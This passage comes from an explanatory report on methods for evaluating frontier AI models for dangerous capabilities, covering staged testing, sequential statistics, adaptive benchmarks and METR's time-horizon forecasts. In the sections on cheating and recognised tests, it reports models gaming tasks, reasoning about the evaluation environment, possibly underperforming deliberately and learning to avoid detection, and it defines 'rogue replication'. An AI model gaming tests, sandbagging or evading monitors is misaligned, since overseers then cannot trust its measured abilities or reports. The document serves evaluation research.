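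Evaluators could waste the most effort by preparing for the wrong risk. METR's software tasks did little to show whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might commit sabotage, and cheating later undermined the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on the enlarged task suite. Evaluators can limit the waste by first preparing what almost any test needs, such as agreements with developers, sandboxes, computing quota and a questionnaire. They can also avoid building in assumptions about the danger. The COVID-19 study that started in January 2020 could enrol patients with a "high likelihood of infection". *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* explains that a protocol for an unknown disease can't assume that a diagnostic test exists.

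General preparation has limits, because someone still has to write tasks for each danger. The British studies converted well partly because researchers ask many of the same questions about influenza and COVID-19, such as which patients need a hospital bed. Hacking, biological weapons and sabotage have much less in common, so AI evaluators should expect to convert fewer than eight in nine of their prepared studies.

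## Running an experiment in stages and reporting partial results

Even a well-prepared evaluator can run out of time before finishing an experiment. A staged design divides the experiment into parts that each produce a usable result, and specifies in advance which results at one stage lead to the next stage.

| Stage | Model tested | What the result can support | What leads to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
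| Quick screen | An early checkpoint | A list of dangers to examine closely, and any ability the checkpoint has clearly shown | A success on a dangerous task, a score near a threshold, or a clear rise over the previous model |
| Main test | The version meant for release | The release decision, for the risks and settings tested | An inconclusive result, unexpected behaviour, or a risk that takes months to study |
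| Slower studies | The released version | Changes to safeguards, warnings to people at risk, and baselines for later models | A result that contradicts the main test reopens the question of safeguards |

An early screening test can reveal a dangerous ability, but it can't show that the released model will lack one. If an early checkpoint breaks into a test network, the released version probably can too, unless later training removes the ability. A checkpoint that fails may still gain the ability in later training. In August 2026, while testing its upcoming Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had reached this level, but the early warning gave the company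 a reason to prepare stronger safeguards before testing was complete.

The main test needs fresh runs. Suppose a screen covers ten dangerous capabilities and the evaluator follows up on the three with the highest scores. Those scores are probably somewhat too high, because luck helped put them in the top three, and pooling the screening runs with the main test would bias the final result upward. The evaluator should also run a few tasks on the other seven capabilities, since the version meant for release may be better at them than the screened checkpoint was.

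Slower studies, such as uplift trials, can start once the model is public, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version's safeguards and rate limits make it a poor substitute for special access. They also want evaluators to keep access to the same version after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the runs. An evaluator should negotiate both kinds of access before launch.

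UK AISI published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version. OpenAI may therefore have known the findings before launch. The published report served to warn defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a companion post in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

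### Checking that a later checkpoint is close enough

Results from an early checkpoint can inform the release decision only if the released version is similar enough. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers who tested only an earlier version to estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released one. There is no established method for this, but they suggest running both versions on a benchmark on which scores can still improve, or describing how the two versions' training differed.

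An evaluator could make the comparison in four steps:

1. Choose tasks that the early checkpoint solves some of the time, plus a few that it always fails.
2. Decide how large a rise in the score would leave the earlier conclusion unchanged.
3. Run both versions on these tasks with the same scaffold and token limit.
4. Keep the earlier results only if the whole confidence interval for the rise is below the limit chosen in step 2, and the new version solves none of the tasks that the old one always failed.

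The limit in step 2 depends on how far the early score was from the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a rise of ten points changes the decision for a checkpoint that scored 45% but not for one that scored 20%.

Suppose both versions try the same 100 tasks once, and each solves ten that the other fails. The estimated difference is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 percentage points. That interval is narrow enough for the checkpoint that scored 20% but far too wide for the one that scored 45%. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small comparison can easily miss a large change. In a propensity test, the evaluator should also compare how often the two versions recognise that they are being tested.

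UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much results can differ between checkpoints of a model. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts and did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

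The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally able, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The completions of Cooling Tower are more informative, because the earlier checkpoint had not shown that ability. AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks would have helped little, since Mythos Preview already succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in that suite.

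### Why repeated looks at the data mislead

An interim analysis is a planned look at the data before the experiment is complete. It lets an evaluator report a clear danger early, but each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm. With the usual 5% significance threshold at each look, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% for two equally spaced looks and 14% for five. These rates are lower than the roughly 10% and 23% that independent looks would give, because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

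One remedy is to demand stronger evidence at the early looks. O'Brien–Fleming limits, proposed in 1979, do this while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. They apply to the z-score, the difference between two groups divided by its standard error. With a single look, the difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With two equally spaced looks, the threshold rises to about 2.80 at the first and 1.98 at the second (P values of about 0.005 and 0.048).

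Suppose an evaluator plans 200 runs each of a new model and an old one, and checks the results halfway. After 100 runs each, the new model has misbehaved 18 times and the old one 8 times, so z is 2.10. An evaluator using the ordinary limit would stop and report that the new model is worse. Under O'Brien–Fleming limits, the test continues and ends with 30 cases against 20, which gives a z of 1.51. The evaluator would have needed about 23 cases against 8 to stop halfway under those limits.

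With the extra look at the results, the full experiment needs less than 1% more runs to keep the same power. If the experiment stops early, the measured difference will tend to be too large, because only a large difference could have crossed the limit. The evaluator should therefore report that the test stopped early. Ending a test as soon as the results look reassuring is as misleading as ending it at the first alarming result.

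### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

When each run either succeeds or fails, an evaluator can check the results after every run using the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares how well two possible success rates fit the results so far.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a checkpoint succeeds at a class of dangerous tasks about 5% or about 20% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of concluding 20% when the truth is 5%, and a 10% risk of the opposite mistake. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each run:

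- **After a success:** multiply by 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4.
- **After a failure:** multiply by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.842.
- **Stop and conclude 20%** if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18.
- **Stop and conclude 5%** if the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105.

The test stops after three straight successes, which bring the ratio to 64; after two, it is only 16. The test also stops after fourteen straight failures, which bring the ratio to 0.090; after thirteen, it is 0.107, just above the lower limit. The table gives the stopping points for mixed results.

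| Successes so far | Conclude 20% if this many come within | Conclude 5% if there are still only this many after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14 runs |
| 1 | – | 23 runs |
| 2 | – | 32 runs |
| 3 | 10 runs | 41 runs |
| 4 | 19 runs | 50 runs |

The sequential test takes about 24 runs on average if the true rate is 5%, and about 21 if it is 20%. A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 38. However, roughly one sequential test in eight is still going after 38 runs. The test tends to take longest when the true rate is near 11%, between those two rates. The evaluator should therefore set a maximum number of runs and report the result as unresolved if the test reaches that limit without a decision.

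Fourteen failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 19%, so concluding 5% doesn't establish that the rate is 5% or lower. The test can therefore screen for dangers worth studying, but it can't provide assurance that a danger is rare. The runs must be independent, so each should use a different task.

A sequential test can save computing but take longer. If each run lasts 15 hours, fourteen runs take almost nine days one after another and 15 hours all at once. Running seven at a time and checking after each batch would take 30 hours. Checking less often is safe because the limits already allow for a check after every run. An evaluator with a tight deadline and a generous rate limit should use large batches or run everything at once.

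### Choosing test items adaptively

Another way to save runs is to choose the test items as the results come in. Many items in a suite provide little information about a particular model, because it is almost certain to pass or fail them. Adaptive selection relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. From earlier models' results, the evaluator estimates each item's difficulty, *b*, and its discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a model of ability θ (theta), the chance of success and the information from the item are:

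*P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

*information = a²P(1 − P)*

The evaluator starts with a guess at the model's ability, runs the most informative item for that level, updates the estimate, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough. An item the model has a 50% chance of passing provides about five times as much information as an equally discriminating item it has a 95% chance of passing. Because the evaluator keeps choosing items the model passes about half the time, the raw success rate means little, and the evaluator has to report the estimated ability instead.

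Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks, where "ability" means responding safely. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, the method used only six prompts, chosen for each model, and ranked ten previously unseen models almost as the full benchmark did. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. Three other benchmarks required between 5% and 20% of their items to reach a correlation of at least 0.90.

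The adaptive method did not always beat random selection. Random selection worked just as well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

When a decision depends on a threshold, the evaluator needs to know the error in the estimate itself as well as having a good ranking. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) stopped testing each model once the standard error of its ability estimate fell below a set limit. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they needed 41 of 5,600 items, and their ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average. Most models lie between about −3 and 3 on this scale. For an item with a discrimination of 1 and a success rate near 50%, an error of 0.157 changes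 the predicted rate by about four percentage points.

These savings may be smaller when a new model is much stronger than its predecessors, which is when a safety test matters most. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found that methods based on earlier models' results can lose much of their advantage over random sampling in that case. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed short versions of the benchmarks, leaving out items that nearly all the earlier models had handled alike. In a test of dangerous abilities, that rule would remove the tasks every earlier model had failed, but an evaluator needs to know if a new model succeeds on one of them. The hardest tasks should therefore stay in the test even if the method would drop them.

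Adaptive selection has so far brought modest gains for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a set of coding tasks, and its advantage over random selection had disappeared by about 40 tasks. The paper's best version also needs earlier results for the same model with a different scaffold, which an evaluator won't have on the day a new model arrives. Choosing items one at a time also takes longer than running them all together. Adaptive selection is most useful when the main constraint is the rate limit, the cost of runs or the supply of human graders.

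### Using a limited release to buy time

A developer can release a model in stages too, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners. It announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the partners used it to find weaknesses in their own software. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says the model had already been available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks.

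UK AISI's stronger result came out on Wednesday 13 May, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That was 26 working days after the announcement, longer than the 20 working days that the European Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. If Anthropic had launched the model publicly on 7 April, the result would have come five weeks too late to inform the decision on public access. Because the release was limited, Anthropic could still consider the result when making that decision.

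Partners' experience is useful evidence, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious software vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may have caused the rise, but Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same faults with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos. Giving an older model the same budget on the same code would have helped separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money.

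The extra time also brings risks. Partners may misuse the model or let others access it, and Maheshwari and colleagues warn that rules written for public releases may not cover the risks of internal use. The developer also decides when the limited period ends. Naming the tests that must finish before access widens would make it harder for the developer to end the period early for commercial reasons.

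### When an early number is quoted as final

A partial result can mislead people long after a better one exists. Epoch AI found that some of the benchmark scores for Mythos Preview came from an early internal checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who relied on those scores argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. They were right about that checkpoint, but Glasswing partners had a much stronger version. On Epoch AI's combined index, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

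AISI was careful about the limits of its April result. It said that the model's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. It also warned that the model's failure on Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, didn't necessarily show weakness against such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. But AISI identified the model only as Claude Mythos Preview, so readers couldn't know that a stronger checkpoint existed.

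People often repeat a score without its caveats, so the most important caveat should be part of the score's name, as in "Mythos Preview, early checkpoint, interim". When the evaluator has a better measurement, they should add it to the original page as well as publishing it on a new one.

### What to put in a partial report

The STREAM standard has 28 criteria, and a reader can mark a report as satisfying each one fully, partly or not at all. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They don't consider it sufficient for uplift trials, but most of the criteria also suit other automated tests. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report can meet every criterion and still describe a weak test.

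The table applies the most relevant criteria to a hypothetical hacking test that is only partly complete. The expiry date and the next step are additions to the standard.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Second release candidate, with safeguards off. The launch version scored within 9 points of it on 100 shared tasks |
| Not tested | Networks with active defenders; help to human attackers |
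| Elicitation effort | Two people for four days; one scaffold; 10 million tokens per attempt, with scores still rising at that limit |
| Result and confidence | 12 successes on 60 tasks (20%, 95% confidence interval 12% to 32%), at the first of two planned looks |
| What would change the conclusion | A rate above 50%, or a success on either of the two hardest tasks; registered before testing |
| Time to interpret the results | Two working days |
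| Expiry date | 90 days after the test, or sooner if the developer changes the model or a new scaffold raises the score by 10 points |
| Next step | Test against active defenders, with a named leader and a report due 12 weeks after launch |

The confidence interval covers only chance variation, not weak elicitation, so the report needs to describe the elicitation effort separately. McCaslin and colleagues ask for details such as the prompts, tools, token limits and staff time, because readers can't tell from a phrase like "custom fine-tuning" how hard the evaluator tried.

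A report should say which way each limitation probably biases the result, so that readers know whether to adjust it up or down. In UK AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra, some limitations made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security lists the absence of a security team responding to the intrusion, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a set-up error that gave the models more access than the institute had intended. Other limitations may have made the models look less capable than they are, because the institute expected that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

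After a result's expiry date, readers should not rely on it without a new check. STREAM doesn't require an expiry date, but it calls for developers to predict how much better elicitation could improve the model's performance over the next three to six months. If a developer expects the score to cross a threshold in four months, the result should expire before then. An expiry date also reduces the risk that someone will quote an interim number a year later.

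### Follow-ups that never happen

Follow-up studies are easy to drop. The developer has already launched the model and may see the study mainly as a source of bad news, while the evaluator has the next model to test. At the pace of releases in early 2026, a 12-week follow-up will usually still be running when the next model arrives. If the same people run the follow-up and test the new model, they will tend to prioritize whichever is due first.

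In April, UK AISI said it would follow up its work by building simulations with stronger defences, because Mythos Preview had faced none. It spent five months building the one it used for its December report, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By then, almost eight months after the first result, OpenAI had the newest models to test. How Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended network had become a less urgent question than how its successors would do.

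An evaluator can make a follow-up study more likely by reserving staff and money for it before the main test begins, and by getting the developer to agree in writing to continued access. The developer also needs a reason to want the study finished. If temporary safeguards stay in place until the evaluator reports the results, delay costs the developer money. This doesn't work if the safeguards expire on a fixed date, because the developer can wait for them to end.

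## Reusing results and forecasts across successive models

An evaluator that can't finish a new study before release may be able to reuse an old one. Suppose it assessed a model thoroughly in August, and the developer has a new one ready by November. If a light test shows that the new model is only slightly better, most of the August conclusions may still hold.

### The small-step argument

The argument has five premises, and a light test can check only some of them.

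| Premise | How an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|
| The earlier model was safe by a known margin | Find the level of ability at which its full assessment would have reached a different conclusion |
| The new model is only slightly more capable | Run both models on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and limits |
| Nothing else that affects the risk has changed, such as the architecture, the training incentives or what the model can access | Ask the developer, and confirm the answers where inside access allows |
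| The new model isn't hiding its abilities | Read its reasoning, and compare its scores with other benchmarks and with the gain the developer expected |
| Risk rises gradually with ability | Include tasks that every earlier model failed, because a first success may matter more than a small rise in the average |

METR relied on this argument in November 2025, in the two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI interrupted with a warning about a faulty checkpoint. Three months earlier, METR had concluded that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to enable either AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or "rogue replication", in which a model acquires resources and keeps itself running without human control. METR defined "incremental" as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in architecture or access that affects the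 risk.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, 17% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5's time horizon had been about 47% longer than o3's on the same suite. METR also gave the new model two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. Like GPT-5, it failed all five attempts at each project.

The 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An interval this wide doesn't rule out a claim about a 17% difference, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models alike. When METR left out seven faulty tasks, both estimates rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them barely changed. An evaluator making a small-step argument should therefore calculate a confidence interval for the ratio instead of comparing two separate intervals.

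The third premise rested on OpenAI's unverified answers to METR's questionnaire. OpenAI also supported the second premise by telling METR that the measured abilities were consistent with the growth in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods).

Small increases can also add up to a large one. Thirteen successive rises of 17% would take the time horizon from 2 hours 40 minutes to 20 hours, although each rise alone would pass as incremental. The evaluator can avoid overlooking the total by comparing each new model with the last one it assessed in full, and by deciding in advance how large the total rise may be before it repeats the full assessment.

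### Similar models under the European Code

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign the EU's Code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. One exemption covers a model that the company can show is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark performance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that "similarly safe or safer" models are exempt from the requirement to publish summaries of safety frameworks and model reports.

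METR's argument allows the new model to be noticeably more capable, provided it stays well below a dangerous level, while the Code's exemption requires the two models to be alike. An easy benchmark can undermine this apparently stricter condition by making very different models look alike. If both score 98%, there is almost no room for a difference to show. A company claiming the exemption should use benchmarks on which the older model still fails a substantial share of the tasks.

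### METR's six-month forecast

METR also wanted to know whether OpenAI's next models would be safe, including any it was already using internally. Its earlier definition of "incremental" was of little help, because nobody can tell whether a future model fits the definition until someone has tested it. METR acknowledged this circularity and instead set a period of six months, then estimated the highest time horizon OpenAI's models could plausibly reach in that period. The calculation had three steps:

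1. **Resample the data.** METR used a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing results. For time horizons, it samples families of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years and a current horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. **Allow for unreleased models.** METR treated the current horizon as if OpenAI had reached it 60 days earlier, because the company might have had similarly capable models in internal use before the release.
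3. **Take a high percentile.** For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, the value that only 2.5% of the resamples exceeded.

Within each resample, the projection is:

*future horizon = current horizon × 2^((days ahead + 60) ÷ doubling time in days)*

This method gave an upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable variants would give estimates below 20 hours. METR had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI shared anything on the subject, and confidential information from OpenAI later made METR more confident in the 20-hour bound.

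The table applies the formula to 19 April 2026, 151 days after METR's report, and shows how strongly the answer depends on the two inputs.

| Doubling time | Starting from 2h40m (central estimate) | Starting from 5h50m (top of the interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5h18m | 11h35m |
| 4 months | 8h51m | 19h21m |
| 89 days | 13h48m | 30h10m |

METR's original 2025 paper discussed the first two doubling times, seven months for the long-run trend and four for the more recent one. METR's upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes falls between the results of applying those two rates to a high starting point. The 89-day doubling time comes from METR's January 2026 re-estimate of growth since 2024 on its enlarged task suite. At that rate, growth from the central estimate would come close to METR's upper estimate. The rate describes leading models from several developers, not just OpenAI's, but it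 suggests that the forecast was less cautious than the term "97.5th percentile" implies. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that AI time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months.

The percentile accounts for uncertainty about the tasks and the past growth rate, but not for a change in the trend. METR said that an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could make the forecast wrong, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

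Even if the forecast was right, METR still had to show that a model with a 20-hour horizon would be safe. Its main argument was that such a model would be too unreliable. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the model would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. People would have to check its work, and in some areas reviewing and correcting code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, which alone would rule out a tenfold speed-up there. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

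### What happened by April 2026

The table lists METR's later estimates, all made with the enlarged suite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives the estimate that counts cheating as failure, which METR doesn't consider robust.

| Model | Developer | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6h34m |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6h30m |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5h42m |
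| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11h18m |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11h59m |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | April 2026 (limited) | 16 hours or more |

The OpenAI models with published estimates stayed well within the forecast, and the highest figure before the end of April was less than half the forecast's upper estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, but METR's log has no time horizon for it. The forecast also covered models that OpenAI hadn't released, so the published figures can't fully confirm it.

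In March 2026, METR measured the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This is above the forecast's upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which used the growth rate of OpenAI's models, because Mythos is Anthropic's. The forecast and the measurement also use different scales. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR enlarged its task suite, and a similar adjustment would raise the forecast's upper estimate to nearly 21 hours. The Mythos interval includes both the original and the adjusted estimate.

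The result shows the danger of applying one company's forecast to the whole industry. A government that read METR's report as a limit on what any AI could do by April would probably have been wrong. The interval also leaves open whether Mythos had passed 20 hours, the level METR had judged safe for OpenAI's models.

Another forecast failed more clearly. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict the time horizon of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their median prediction was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when they tested that model, its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, was above their prediction for 2028. Evaluators should give forecasts of this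 kind an early expiry date and replace them as soon as a model exceeds them.

### How a task suite wears out

Both the small-step argument and the forecast depend on the same task suite continuing to measure better models. A suite becomes less able to do this as models start to pass almost all of its tasks. METR enlarged its suite at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new version "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to its log on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

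The limit comes from a shortage of long tasks, with none over 30 hours even in the enlarged suite. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits this curve to a model's results:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's horizon is half an hour, many tasks fall on both sides of *h* and help determine the curve. Few tasks are longer than *h* for a model with a horizon near 16 hours, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model did on much shorter tasks.

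A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With the original data, the curve had to be shallow enough to allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted better and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

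Fitting other reasonable curves mattered almost as much, lowering recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. The human completion times are also noisy, with 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of about three of the estimated true time. Correcting for that noise might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR's researcher was very uncertain about the size of the effect. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. An error of that size could create or hide a step as large as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

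The suite was already close to its limit when METR made its forecast. To find out how long a horizon the suite could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR considered both figures biased upward. The suite at the time therefore probably couldn't have measured the 20-hour level METR was arguing about.

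### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

Near a suite's limit, a few disputed runs can change the result completely. METR had three ways to treat the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
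| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Discarding the cheating attempts, a seemingly neutral compromise, left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success instead of failure had raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, the same choice changed the estimate by a factor of more than 23. The newer model cheated more, and its abilities were also much closer to the limit of what the suite could measure.

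METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was reasonable, but it weakens the small-step argument. In November 2025, METR had measured the size of the step. By June 2026, it was inferring that the step was small, partly from the assumption that progress was following its usual path, which is the assumption the test was supposed to check.

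Before reusing a suite, an evaluator should repeat the analysis with each defensible curve and each treatment of cheating. If the ratio between the new and old models varies across these analyses by more than the step the evaluator wants to detect, the suite can no longer support an argument that the new model is only a small step beyond the old one. It may still show that a model is above some lower level of ability.

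### Leaked tasks and recognised tests

Reusing tasks also gives developers and models more chances to become familiar with them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Most models' time horizons change by 5% to 10% when METR excludes the public tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

A handful of tasks can move the estimate by 40% without a leak, even though such a change looks like evidence of one. Nearly all of the difference here came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 scored 100% on one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, which are what RE-Bench consists of.

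Keeping the answers secret doesn't fully solve the problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that every task's topic is public, and that METR's original data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 were. A developer that trained its model on those topics could raise the score without seeing any of the tasks, and might do so inadvertently. An evaluator can guard against this by reserving some tasks on undisclosed topics and checking whether the new model gains as much on them.

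Models are also probably more likely to recognise a well-known suite as a test. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could identify METR's tasks fairly easily. The monitor METR used to search the model's reasoning for deliberate underperformance had caught only 79% of artificial examples. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

A good result on a propensity test can be a reason for concern. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A propensity score that stays the same or improves is therefore weak support for the argument that a new model is only a small step from the old one, unless the evaluator also shows that the new model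 doesn't recognise tests more often than the old one.

### Calibrating a fast benchmark against a slow trial

An evaluator can also reuse the results of human uplift trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider laboratory trials impractical for every new release. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) proposes running a trial about twice a year and using the results to interpret benchmark scores. Between trials, developers would run the benchmark on every model.

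Biology benchmarks were easier to interpret when models did worse than experts, because a low score helped rule out serious danger. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score shows that a model knows a lot, but it doesn't show whether a beginner can use that knowledge in a laboratory.

Suppose three models scored 40%, 55% and 70% on a benchmark, and trials of them found uplifts of 2, 5 and 8 percentage points. These results lie on a straight line, so the predicted uplift for a new model that scored 75% would be 9 points. A developer could make that prediction on the day it finished running the benchmark. A prediction for a model that scored 95% would be much less reliable, because that score is well outside the range of the trials.

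No one has yet fitted such a line for laboratory work. Active Site's trial supplies at most one point, and that point doesn't represent a single model, because participants used several models that changed during the study. It is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for the difference in completing all three core tasks runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. Two trials of that precision could distinguish two models' uplifts only if the uplifts differed by at least about 11 points, so fitting a useful line would take larger trials or models much further apart in ability.

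The type of task also matters. In February 2026, the month of Active Site's paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that beginners with AI outperformed both experts and beginners with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks. A benchmark calibrated against that study would predict large uplift, unlike one calibrated against Active Site's trial. Evaluators should therefore calibrate against the activity they are worried about.

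The relationship between benchmark scores and uplift can also change while the models stay the same. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though showing the model a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. As people get better at using AI, the same score may correspond to more uplift. The trials also have to be comparable. Gupta and colleagues define in advance who counts as a non-expert. In biology, this means someone who has completed at least one relevant college course but doesn't have a degree in the subject. If a later trial admitted graduates, its organisers couldn't tell whether a different result came from the model or the participants.

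METR's proposal depends on releases being reversible. If a trial finds high uplift four months after a release, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded. The proposal also assumes that a few months of higher risk are tolerable, because at the early-2026 pace of releases, a leading company would launch three or four frontier models between half-yearly trials.

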